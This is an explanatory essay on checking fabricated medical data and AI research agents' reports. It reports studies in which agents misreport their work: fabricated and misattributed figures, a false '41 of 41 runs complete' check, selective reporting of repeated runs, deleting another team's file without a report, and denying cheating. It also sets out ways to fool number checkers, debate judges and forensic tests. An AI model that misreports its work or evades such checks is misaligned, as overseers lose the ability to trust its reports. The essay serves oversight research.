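Carlisle could find copied blocks because inventing thousands of plausible values by hand is tedious. AI has removed most of that work. For *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets* (2025), Taloni, Coco and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to invent patients for three imaginary trials of eye treatments. According to Scimex's *Fake medical datasets created by ChatGPT are pretty hard to spot*, the first 12 datasets contained 103 signs of fakery, such as clinic visits at weekends and names that didn't fit the patient's sex. The team then had a customised version of ChatGPT improve the datasets, and four of the 12 then looked completely authentic.

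Matthias Wjst, a member of the team, had previously argued in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* that credible fakes were much harder to produce than news coverage suggested. The team made its datasets in November 2024, as he notes in *Fighting AI with AI*, and models have improved greatly since then.

The eight improved datasets that still showed signs of fakery offer little reassurance, because a fabricator can run the forensic tests before submitting and try again until a dataset passes. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of passing, five independent attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one dataset that passes. Carlisle remarks that authors could use his methods to check their data, "authentic or not".

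Models can also generate data to match averages chosen in advance. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, gave three language models summary statistics for patients with hip fractures and asked each for 1,000 patient records. One model's averages differed from the targets by a mean of only 0.027 standard deviations, and another's by 0.164. A fabricator could therefore write the results table first and then have a model generate patient records to fit it. Averages are easier to match than the relationships between variables, so an analyst might still find unnatural relationships in the data.

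A data requirement still helps editors find honest mistakes and stops people who won't make the effort to fake a spreadsheet well. But it no longer makes faking much harder. If checks like Carlisle's begin to find less false data, fraud may have become rarer, or fabricators may have better tools. Audits at the source don't have this weakness, because they check for real patients, which a language model can't produce.

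### The same demand on an AI agent

For an AI research agent, the equivalent of raw data is the code it ran, the files it produced and the full log of what it did. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how much this material helps a checker. They collected projects from two AI research systems. Half of the projects had a known fault, such as training a model on the test questions or reporting only the most favourable result. They planted the fault where it was rare. Another AI model then judged whether each project had the fault.

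The checker was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. With all three, it caught 78% of the faults but also raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a fault, only about 22% of its alarms would be correct, so an alarm, like a flag from Carlisle's baseline test, is only a reason to look more closely.

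The extra files reveal things that a paper can leave out. Luo and colleagues gave one system test data with 20% or 30% of the answers deliberately made wrong, so a correctly measured score could hardly exceed 80% or 70%. In three of its 20 runs, the system reported 100%. It had often used only part of the data, or data it had made up, and its papers didn't always mention this. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every paper an AI system produces.

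Several objections to data requirements are weaker for AI agents than for human authors. A computer can record an agent's work automatically for very little money, and an agent can't take a rejected report to another overseer the way an author can take a rejected paper to another journal. But reading the logs is expensive. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) write in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that AI systems produce large volumes of logs and that researchers still have no standard way to analyse them.

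An agent that writes its own log can invent it, just as an author can make up data to order. Here too, the overseer needs records that the agent can't edit. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may also miss misconduct that leaves no trace in the logs.

Intermediate files can make faking much more expensive if they are hard to produce without doing the work. During the hospital's three-week training run, the agent could save a copy of the model every hour, along with the random seeds and training data for that hour. The overseer could then pick an hour at random, rerun the training from the saved copy, and check that it produces the next one, apart from small rounding differences between chips. At $400,000 for 504 hours, each check costs about $800. Ten checks cost 2% of the run and have a 65% chance of catching an agent that faked a tenth of the hours. For every hour to pass, the agent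 would have to do nearly all of the training.

The overseer could then test the final model itself instead of relying on the agent's table of error rates. The hospital would still need the bill for the chips to check whether the agent had trained four other models and reported only the best one, because the saved copies wouldn't show that.

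## How far AI research agents' reports match their work

Suppose the hospital's agent really does train the small model. It tests both models on 10,000 letters and puts this table in its report.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with any error | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| Letters with a wrong dose | 0.94% | 0.57% |
| Letters a nurse had to rewrite | 8.3% | 7.9% |

All three figures for the small model are misleading. The 7.9% is fabricated, because nobody counted the letters that nurses rewrote. The 0.57% is a real result but is misattributed, because it comes from a test on short letters only. The 4.2% is real and correctly labelled but selectively reported, because the agent repeated the last day of training ten times with different random seeds, got 5.0% on average, and reported only the best result.

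An overseer with the agent's files can expose the fabrication by looking for a count of rewritten letters and finding none. The 0.57% is in the files, so to expose the misattribution the overseer has to check which test produced that number. Neither check helps with the 4.2%, because it did come from the run that the report describes. To find out about the other nine attempts, the overseer needs a complete list of runs or a bill that shows nine extra days of chip rental.

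### Twenty-one papers out of 135

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents report their work on real open problems in *Into the Unknown*. They recruited ten scientists, mostly from American national laboratories, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. The scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers that nobody had published, and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers. The agents had the original paper with its code and data, internet access and no time limit.

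Each agent had to submit its code and logs along with its paper. It received the rules in advance, including that every number must trace back to a log entry. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then judged each submission four times against a list of specific questions. A paper passed the integrity audit only if it passed every integrity question.

Twenty-one of the 135 papers passed. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. None of the other six agents' papers passed. Only one of the 21 papers was also complete, and none met the scientists' standard for a successful follow-up.

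So few papers passed partly because the audit was strict. Each paper faced about 18 integrity questions and passed about 72% of them on average, so many papers failed despite passing most of the questions. But strictness doesn't fully explain the result, because the same six agents still had no passes when Lee and colleagues counted a paper as passing if it got 90% of the questions right.

In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, and in 85 some numbers contradicted the recorded evidence. Sixty-eight papers claimed work the agent hadn't completed. Only two presented results as computed by the agent's program when the agent had typed them in.

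Some of the false claims began with a careless check. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had accepted a limited check as proof of something broader, or had ignored evidence against its result. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but the program that launched its experiments covered them at only one. The agent then wrote a completeness check that used the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned experiments had never started. An agent that trusts such a check can report false results without intending to deceive.

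Lee and colleagues note that Hui Chen and colleagues found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of the coding-agent tasks in an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench (2025). That figure combines fabricated results with results that were invalid for other reasons, so it doesn't measure how often agents fabricate results.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, used the files from *Into the Unknown* to separate invented numbers from misattributed ones. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Forty-five were settings or other numbers that weren't results. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files, but only as the result of a different experiment, measure or run, and six had no source in the files.

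The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had approved, so it overstates how accurate the papers were. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another credited a new method with the score of the older method it was being compared with.

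They conclude that the typical failure is misattribution rather than invention. The 81% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an invented number can match something in the files by coincidence. To measure how often that happens, they shifted each of 1,351 numbers from the papers by seven units in its last decimal place and searched for the altered values. About 88% matched something, or 72% when the search skipped bulk data such as long lists of measurements. So even if agents had invented every unsupported number, a similar share might have turned up in their files.

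The lines that the numbers matched are better evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that only a few matches were to unrelated lines. In one of those, a paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of quantum operations, and the only match was a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. That could easily be a coincidence, but a number that matches a standard deviation of the quantity the paper discusses is much more likely to be a mix-up.

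The study also leaves out whole numbers and claims made in words, covering only decimals, percentages and numbers in scientific notation. But the judge's typical complaints were about whole numbers, such as a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had used nine. The 68 papers that claimed uncompleted work made false statements of this kind. Misattribution therefore seems to be the main problem with the decimal results in these papers, but agents may still often invent claims about how much work they did.

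Developers can prevent many misattributions by having software copy results directly from the files into the paper, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend. This stops an agent from mistyping a number or forgetting which run it came from, but not from deliberately choosing the wrong file.

### Tracing a number to its source

Searching the agent's files for the reported number is the obvious automatic check, and it is nearly useless. It accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one of Alfaqeeh and colleagues' two samples and 95% in the other.

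Their own checker also compares descriptions. It collects each number from the paper with the words around it or, for numbers in tables, with the row label, column heading and caption. It then collects every number in the agent's result files, along with its labels. It ignores code, notes and drafts of the paper, because an agent can write a number there without running any experiment.

Next, the checker finds every entry that rounds to the reported number and scores how well its labels fit the description in the paper. If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words in the entry's labels, the score is

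|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|).

The numerator counts the words the two descriptions share. The denominator lowers the score of entries with long, general labels that would overlap with almost anything. Suppose the hospital's table describes 0.57% with the words "small", "model", "wrong" and "dose", and a file contains 0.57% with the label "small model wrong dose short letters". The descriptions share four words and contain six different words between them, so the score is 4/√(6 × 4), or about 0.82. The log line "step 12 took 0.57 seconds" shares no words with the table's description, so it scores 0.

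Finally, the checker repeats the search with ten decoys, made by moving the reported number up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in its last decimal place. It certifies the reported number only if that number scores at least 0.12 and scores higher than every decoy. Without the decoys, a file with hundreds of similarly labelled results could support almost any number.

Real descriptions usually have more words, so real scores tend to be lower than 0.82. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half chain entropy bits", scored the match at 0.38 and certified the reported number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the number, and the human labellers agreed that the setting was the wrong source.

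The checker certified 85 of the 211 results that people had labelled, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had fixed its rules before labelling anything, so they couldn't have tuned it to get this result. But they estimate that it can certify only about 23% of the results in papers like these.

The checker didn't certify 126 numbers, but people traced 80 of them to the right source. An overseer who penalised agents for every uncertified number would therefore mostly penalise accurate reporting. It makes more sense to accept the certified numbers and have people check the others, starting with those that matter most to the decision.

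The checker also has a weakness that an agent could exploit. In the example above, 0.57% comes from the test on short letters, so the table misattributes it. The checker would still certify it, because the labels share enough words and the decoys probably match nothing relevant. It doesn't search for a number that fits the description better, such as the small model's result on all letters, which an opposing AI system could point out in a debate. The agent also writes the result files itself, so it could put an invented number in a file with a perfect label. The 92% figure applies to agents that had no known reason to try to beat this checker.

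### AI models as checkers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 judge the same numbers, giving it the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries from the files. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, while the checker certified only about half. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them misattributed, compared with seven for the checker.

Opus accepted nearly three times as many unsupported numbers as the checker did, partly because it accepted many more numbers overall. On the 129 results that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 89% of the numbers that each accepted were traceable. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable. An overseer who can't tolerate a mistake should therefore require both to accept a number, while one who mainly wants to find the numbers that need human attention can start with those that Opus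 rejects.

Overseers also need to know how much a verdict on a whole paper depends on which model gives it. The papers GPT-6 Astra audited included some by its own copies and some by another OpenAI model, and these two agents ranked first and second. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Opus 5.5 repeat the audit on 30 of the papers, using the same questions. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents, more in those by Anthropic's agents, and the most in those by open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run.

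Opus was especially lenient towards Anthropic's agents, although with only 30 papers this could be chance. The two judges also ran on different software, which may have affected their verdicts.

Some of the disagreement between the judges may be noise. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that it is real, because each judge gave consistent answers when it graded the same paper again, but Opus graded 26 of the 30 papers only once. In a larger test by Lee and colleagues, Opus gave the same integrity verdict all four times for only 69% of 52 papers, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. The figure "21 out of 135" is also one judge's count, and nobody has established which judge is closer to what a human expert would find. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists about the goals, weaknesses and quality of some of the papers, but not whether the text matched the logs.

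### Reporting only the best run

A report can be selective even when every number in it can be traced correctly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing time on graphics chips and asked them to invent a better way of training language models. It then compared their results with a technique that human researchers had published too recently for either model to know about.

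Both agents made little progress and started repeating nearly identical training runs. Picking the best of such runs can make a useless method look good. If equally good runs have error rates averaging 5.0% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the best of ten will average about 4.2%, the small model's figure in the hospital's table. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only briefly and only for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention its repeats at all.

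Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the published technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch excluded the gain from repeated runs and allowed for how much the method slowed training. Both agents had recognised in their private reasoning that the repeats would inflate their scores, but Owen and Bye say it isn't clear how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

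The judge in Into the Unknown, by contrast, failed papers on only 5% of the questions about selective reporting. This may be because about half of the problems the agents worked on were exploratory and had no single score to improve, so an agent gained less by picking its best run. The judge may also have missed some cases. InnovationEval covered only two agents and one task, so it can't show how common selective reporting is, but it does show that an agent can mislead readers with numbers that are all real.

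### Auditors that can search the whole record

An overseer can check an agent's work much more easily if a system records everything the agent does and lets another agent search the record. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves each step, including its code, data and reasoning. Separate audit agents can then trace a claim to its evidence, rerun an analysis or return to an earlier stage of the project.

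Queen and colleagues tested an audit agent by corrupting some of the claims in the record and asking it to find the corrupted ones. Its F1 score was 96.5%. F1 combines the share of the agent's flags that are correct with the share of errors it finds, so both shares must have been at least 93%.

In one study, people reviewed research that contained planted errors. Those who could use an audit agent reported problems matching the planted errors at nine times the rate of those who had only the paper and the code. The agent also gave them access to records that the other group didn't have, which probably explains part of the difference.

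In ordinary use, the auditors also found that the research agent on one project had gained access to the test data while it was still developing its model. The team located the step where this happened, went back to an earlier saved state, blocked the access and repeated the work.

These results are much better than those of Luo and colleagues' AI judge, but that judge had to find faults in the research itself. If someone instead changes a claim after the work is finished, the rest of the record usually contradicts it, so an auditor has something to find. An agent that invents its results and the log entries that support them may leave no such contradiction.

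### Cheating at the task itself

Agents can also cheat during the work itself. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and each model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

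Cheating rates differ greatly between models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, Faisal reports. The newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

A low cheating rate doesn't guarantee accurate reports. Opus 5.5 rarely cheated in Gray Swan's test, but 11 of its 15 papers in Into the Unknown failed the integrity audit. The tasks were very different, and an agent that follows the rules throughout a long project can still describe it inaccurately.

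Some agents also deny cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Asking an agent whether it cheated is therefore no substitute for checking its work.

### Misreporting is not yet exploitation

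These studies show that agents misreport their work. To show that agents exploit the difficulty of checking, researchers would need evidence that agents misreport more *because* their claims are hard for the overseer to check. That could happen if an agent expects nobody to check, or if its training rewarded false claims that nobody had checked.

Opus 5.5 may have been careful only where it expected a check. In Into the Unknown, the judge asked about 2.4 questions per paper on whether numbers were traceable, usually about the main results, and Opus 5.5 failed 14% of them. But its papers contained about 150 numbers each, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker certified only 14% of those, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

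An agent that was simply more careful with its most important results would do the same. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable but appeared in sentences crowded with other numbers. The agent had calculated others while writing and never saved them. The researchers treat their explanation of the gap as a hypothesis.

In another study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents six days to work on questions from two unpublished papers. The agents could use several AI tools to review their drafts. According to Research & Development World, they gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited it in their final reports. They may have wanted a favourable verdict to show their overseers, or they may just have believed its favourable reviews. The researchers who wrote the original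 papers rejected both agents' work.

InnovationEval offers the best evidence that agents knowingly mislead, but it is also evidence against a careful plan to avoid detection. Fable 5 wrote its reason for repeating its runs in a transcript that Epoch could read. An agent trying to exploit the difficulty of checking its work would probably have given a more respectable reason.

Finding more false claims where checking is harder would not prove that the agent exploited the difficulty. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its numbers wrong throughout a report, and the overseer can check only the easier half and corrects every mistake there. All the remaining mistakes will be in the harder half, although the agent was equally careless in both.

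Work that is hard for the overseer to check is often hard for the agent to check too. In assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, agents reviewed reorganised software from which the experimenters had removed one safeguard. When the code had only moved to new files, and the old and new versions could be compared side by side, agents restored the safeguard in all 36 sessions. In a rewrite of 2,782 lines, they restored it in eight of 74 sessions. Agents that missed it often declared the work complete. An overseer would also have found the large rewrite harder to check, but the agents' own difficulty is enough to explain the false reports.

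### An experiment to separate the two

To test whether an agent exploits expensive checking, an experimenter has to change the reviewer's checking cost without making the agent's work harder. The experimenter could give many copies of one agent the same finished project, including its logs and disappointing results, and ask each copy to write a report. The experimenter would tell half of the copies that the reviewer can rerun any result for a few cents, and the rest that a rerun costs $400,000 and the reviewer can't afford one.

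If both groups make equally many false claims, what they were told about checking made no difference, and carelessness is a better explanation. If the second group makes more, the agents are responding to what they were told. They might still be taking less care rather than deceiving anyone, just as people proofread more thoroughly before an audit. The direction of the extra mistakes would help to tell these apart, because careless mistakes should make the results look worse about as often as better, while deceptive ones would mostly make them look better.

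An agent may also look for mistakes only after a disappointing result, which would raise the share of flattering mistakes in both groups. The experimenter should therefore measure how much higher that share is when the agent believes checks are expensive.

The experiment would need about 700 independent numbers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of false numbers. In practice it would need more, because mistakes in the same report tend to occur together. Checking that many by hand would be slow. It would be much easier to use a project whose correct results the experimenter already knows, so that a program can check the reports.

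The experiment should vary both the effort the agent is told a check takes and the effort it really takes, because the two can have separate effects. The real effort can't affect a single report by an agent that doesn't know it, but in training it determines which false claims go unpunished. The experimenter could train two copies of a model and never mention checks to either. One copy would lose points for false dose results, while its claims about rewritten letters went unchecked, and the other copy would get the reverse. If each copy learned to misreport mainly the results that nobody checked in its own training, the cause would be the pattern of checks rather than the difficulty of the work.

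Bańka and Chudziak's trading experiment comes fairly close to the first of these tests, but it varied the trader's rewards and penalties, not the effort required for checking.

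## Debate between AI systems: checking one step instead of all

An overseer who has no time to read an agent's logs can have another AI system read them. But that system may also be careless or dishonest, so the overseer has to decide which of the two to believe. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed making the two systems compete. Each gives an answer to the same question, and they take turns making short statements to a human judge who could not have answered it alone. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so each system can gain by exposing the other's mistakes.

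In the hospital's case, one system, Alice, might defend the report's claim that the small model gets the dose wrong in only 0.57% of letters. The other, Bob, might reply that this figure comes from a test on short letters. If Alice denies it, Bob can name the file and the line, so the judge reads only that line even though the agent's files may contain millions.

A debate like this follows one line of argument and ignores the rest. That is reasonable if both sides play well, because Bob will choose the strongest objection, and if it fails, the weaker ones would have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a beginner can't judge an expert's move but can watch two experts finish the game and then count the score. Their proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this is true in any particular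 setting is an empirical question.

### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how powerful debate could be in theory. In a small version of their example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue before a judge about how many primes there are below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She has to divide this total between the two halves of the range, and claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob objects to the second claim, so Alice divides the three into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob objects to the second claim again, and Alice says that one of the two primes is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15. Bob disputes that either 14 or 15 is prime, so Alice has to choose one. She chooses 15, the judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

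The judge only had to check that Alice's counts for the halves added up and test whether one number was prime. A range of 16 numbers takes four rounds of halving, and a range of 2^1000 numbers takes a thousand. Counting the primes in the larger range directly would take roughly 2^500 steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite, which is infeasible.

Their general theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Moderate" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) With perfect play, debate gives the right answer to every such problem, and the judge does only a moderate amount of work. Without debaters, a judge who checks written solutions can handle only the problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

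The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob knew where to object because Bob knew the right count for each half. No real system could know those counts in the range up to 2^1000, so Bob would have to guess. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### One gate in a million

In the prime debate, Alice can make up the smaller counts after seeing where Bob has objected. Cross-examination prevents this. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which Alice has to write out the whole computation before Bob responds.

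The computation is a circuit, a network of gates that each take in two bits (zeros or ones) and output one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice, Bob and the judge all know the circuit, but the judge has no time to work through it. Alice says its final output is 0, and Bob says it is 1.

Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then gives the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge looks up what Alice wrote for that gate and for its two inputs, and checks nothing else. If gate 700,001 is an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0, and Alice wrote 1 as its output, Bob wins. If Alice wrote 0, the gate is correct and Alice wins. (Bob also wins by pointing out that Alice wrote 1 for the final output.)

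If Alice's final answer is wrong, Bob can always find a wrong gate. Alice can't lie about the circuit's original inputs, because the judge can look them up, and if every gate followed correctly from its inputs, the final answer would be right. If Alice is honest, there is no wrong gate to point to, so Bob loses.

The judge reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates in the circuit. For a circuit with 2^20 gates, or about a million, the judge reads 20 bits to identify a gate and three more for its output and two inputs, which makes 23. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit, so a circuit with about a billion gates needs 33.

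No other form of debate could let the judge read far fewer bits. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) of them, or about three fewer if the judge chooses bits at random.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to every problem that an ordinary debate can settle. Alice and Bob hold the debate, then Alice writes out the calculation the judge would need to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a wrong step in it. For a question of a million bits, the judge must read at least about 20 bits, and the maximum depends on the size of the judge's calculation. If the calculation needed 10^18 gates, the maximum would be 63 bits, which is still very little reading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they say that around 20 bits are enough however complex the problem is.

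### What the 23 bits leave out

The bound counts only the bits the judge reads. Alice has to write down about a million gate outputs, and Bob may have to check them all to find the wrong one. A laptop could do that in well under a second. But the theorem sets no limit on the debaters' work, so the bound would be similarly small for a computation that no machine could finish.

Debate therefore moves most of the work of checking from the judge to Bob. This helps when human time is expensive and computing is cheap. It helps much less with the hospital's training run, because if the agent faked a single hour of training, Bob might have to repeat nearly all of the $400,000 run to find that hour.

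The bound also applies only if everyone has agreed on a circuit that answers the question, and nobody has one for deciding whether a safety argument is sound. A step in a written argument is usually a sentence or more, and the judge may need to read several earlier pages to understand it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list two relevant open problems: how much the judge has to read when the debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models require as little reading as the theory predicts.

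### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people played all the parts. The questions were physics problems that were hard for the judges. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, such as avoiding precise answers, or making an ambiguous statement and deciding later what it meant.

Barnes and Christiano found remedies for these problems. To deal with ambiguity, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement, so that its opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know how the argument has developed since, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. Nobody can copy a person, so in debates between people, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

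They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that both debaters know are wrong, though neither can find the faulty step.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. The honest debater says the number has smaller factors and supports this with a primality test, a quick calculation that shows whether a number is prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater says it has none, arguing that there are no prime factors below some number X and none above X either.

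The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, because the test has shown that RSA-2048 isn't prime. To say which one, they would have to know whether a factor lies below X. Anyone who could answer that for every X could find the smaller factor by halving the range about a thousand times. An Anthropic researcher used Claude to factor the much smaller RSA-896 in September 2026, but RSA-2048 is still out of reach of ordinary computers (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). In late November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but there was no public evidence for it (Paganini, 2026, *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*).

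The judge can ask the dishonest debater to split the two claims into smaller ones, but the honest debater still won't know which to object to. If the splitting continues until each claim concerns a single number, the judge can test any one of them by division. But there are then more than 10^600 claims and only two are false, so a judge who tests claims at random has almost no chance of finding either.

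Trusting the honest debater's claim that there must be a mistake somewhere doesn't help the judge, because a dishonest debater can say the same about any long argument that is correct. The judge must either accept such objections and reject every long argument, or ignore them and accept the obfuscated ones.

Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would cause trouble in a real debate. The honest debater could explain that factors are notoriously hard to find, so failing to find one in a particular range is only weak evidence that none is there. A mistake in the proof that the primality test works should be much easier to find, so a failed search is good evidence that the proof is correct. But in their physics debates, they could see no such difference between honest and obfuscated arguments.

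The honest physics arguments were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of two of them, and each already had around 30 parts. On the parts that the judge could assess, the debaters' largest disagreement was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of something, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

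Small doubts like these add up. If a conclusion needs 50 independent steps to all be right, and each is 98% likely to be right, the conclusion has only a 36% chance of holding. But any one step a judge looks at is almost certainly right.

The evidence comes from one team's debates, and the team hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. It shows that people can produce arguments of this kind about ordinary physics, but not how often AI debaters would do so. Barnes and Christiano also explain why an expert might know that an argument is wrong but be unable to convince a judge. A physicist may distrust an approach because similar ones have gone wrong before, but have no step-by-step proof that this one is wrong.

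Debaters with unlimited computing power would not have this problem, because they could factor RSA-2048 and point to the false claim. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters' computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. Christiano's claim that a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out may still be true, but the debaters in this case can't locate the flaw.

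### An agreed procedure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) gave the first partial answer in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In their debates, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the work, and the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem directly would take. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

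Everyone first agrees on a procedure, which may include steps that call for human judgement. Alice carries it out and records the result of every step. Bob carries out the same procedure and objects to the first wrong result, and the judge looks only at that step. Finding the mistake takes Bob about as much effort as doing the work, because the procedure determines what each result should be.

This rules out the dishonest argument about RSA-2048. Alice has to carry out a procedure that would show there are no factors below X, not just assert it, and trying every possible factor would take far too many steps to write down. The primality test is short enough to write down, so the honest argument is still allowed.

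The method covers problems whose solution a very patient person could check by reading a complete written record of moderate length. Alice can also propose the solution, such as a plan and an argument that it will work, if a patient person could check the argument the same way. The judge then gets the benefit of reading the whole record without having to read it.

That excludes some of the most important cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that very capable AI systems may reach correct answers by computations that have no such record. A system that has learned to recognise promising drugs from millions of examples might be right without being able to write down reasons a person could check. They leave open whether some form of debate could cover these cases without allowing obfuscated arguments again. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) also describe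 this class of problems as more limited than that of prover-estimator debate, a later method that requires conclusions to hold even if a few of the claims supporting them are wrong.

### When people disagree about a step

Human judgements vary, so in the 2023 paper Alice can also report probabilities. In its example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and the agreed procedure is to collect the published trials, drop those with clear flaws in their methods, and combine the rest. Alice drops a trial and estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. When Bob objects, the judge asks many people about that one trial, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

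Small errors in many such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. To limit this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number K that measures how strongly the final answer depends on the human judgements. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K percentage points. The number of human judgements the debate needs grows with K². K can be as large as the number of steps, in which case the debate doesn't reduce the judge's work.

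Even when K is small, the judge must collect many human answers about the disputed step. With K = 1, the formula in the proof gives about 20 million. Each debate also gives the honest side only a 60% chance of winning, so the judge would need the majority verdict of around 130 debates to be 99% sure. In the theorem, a "constant" number of judgements means one that doesn't grow with the length of the work. A practical protocol would have to accept much rougher estimates. If people always give the same answer to the same question, however, the judge needs to check the disputed step only once.

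The judge also has to tolerate small differences between Alice's estimate and the answers people give. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can exploit this tolerance. It can pass on information unrelated to the question by making its estimates slightly too high or too low, and still win. Each estimate reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The debate may therefore affect the judge in other ways even when the verdict is correct.

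### Someone has to settle the last claim

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate needs two equally able systems, one of which tells the truth, and that this may be unrealistic. Irving and colleagues make the systems equally able by using two copies of the same model, but both copies may miss the same mistake, and then neither will object to it. In doubly-efficient debate, the dishonest side can be much stronger, as long as the honest side can carry out the procedure and predict human judgements very accurately.

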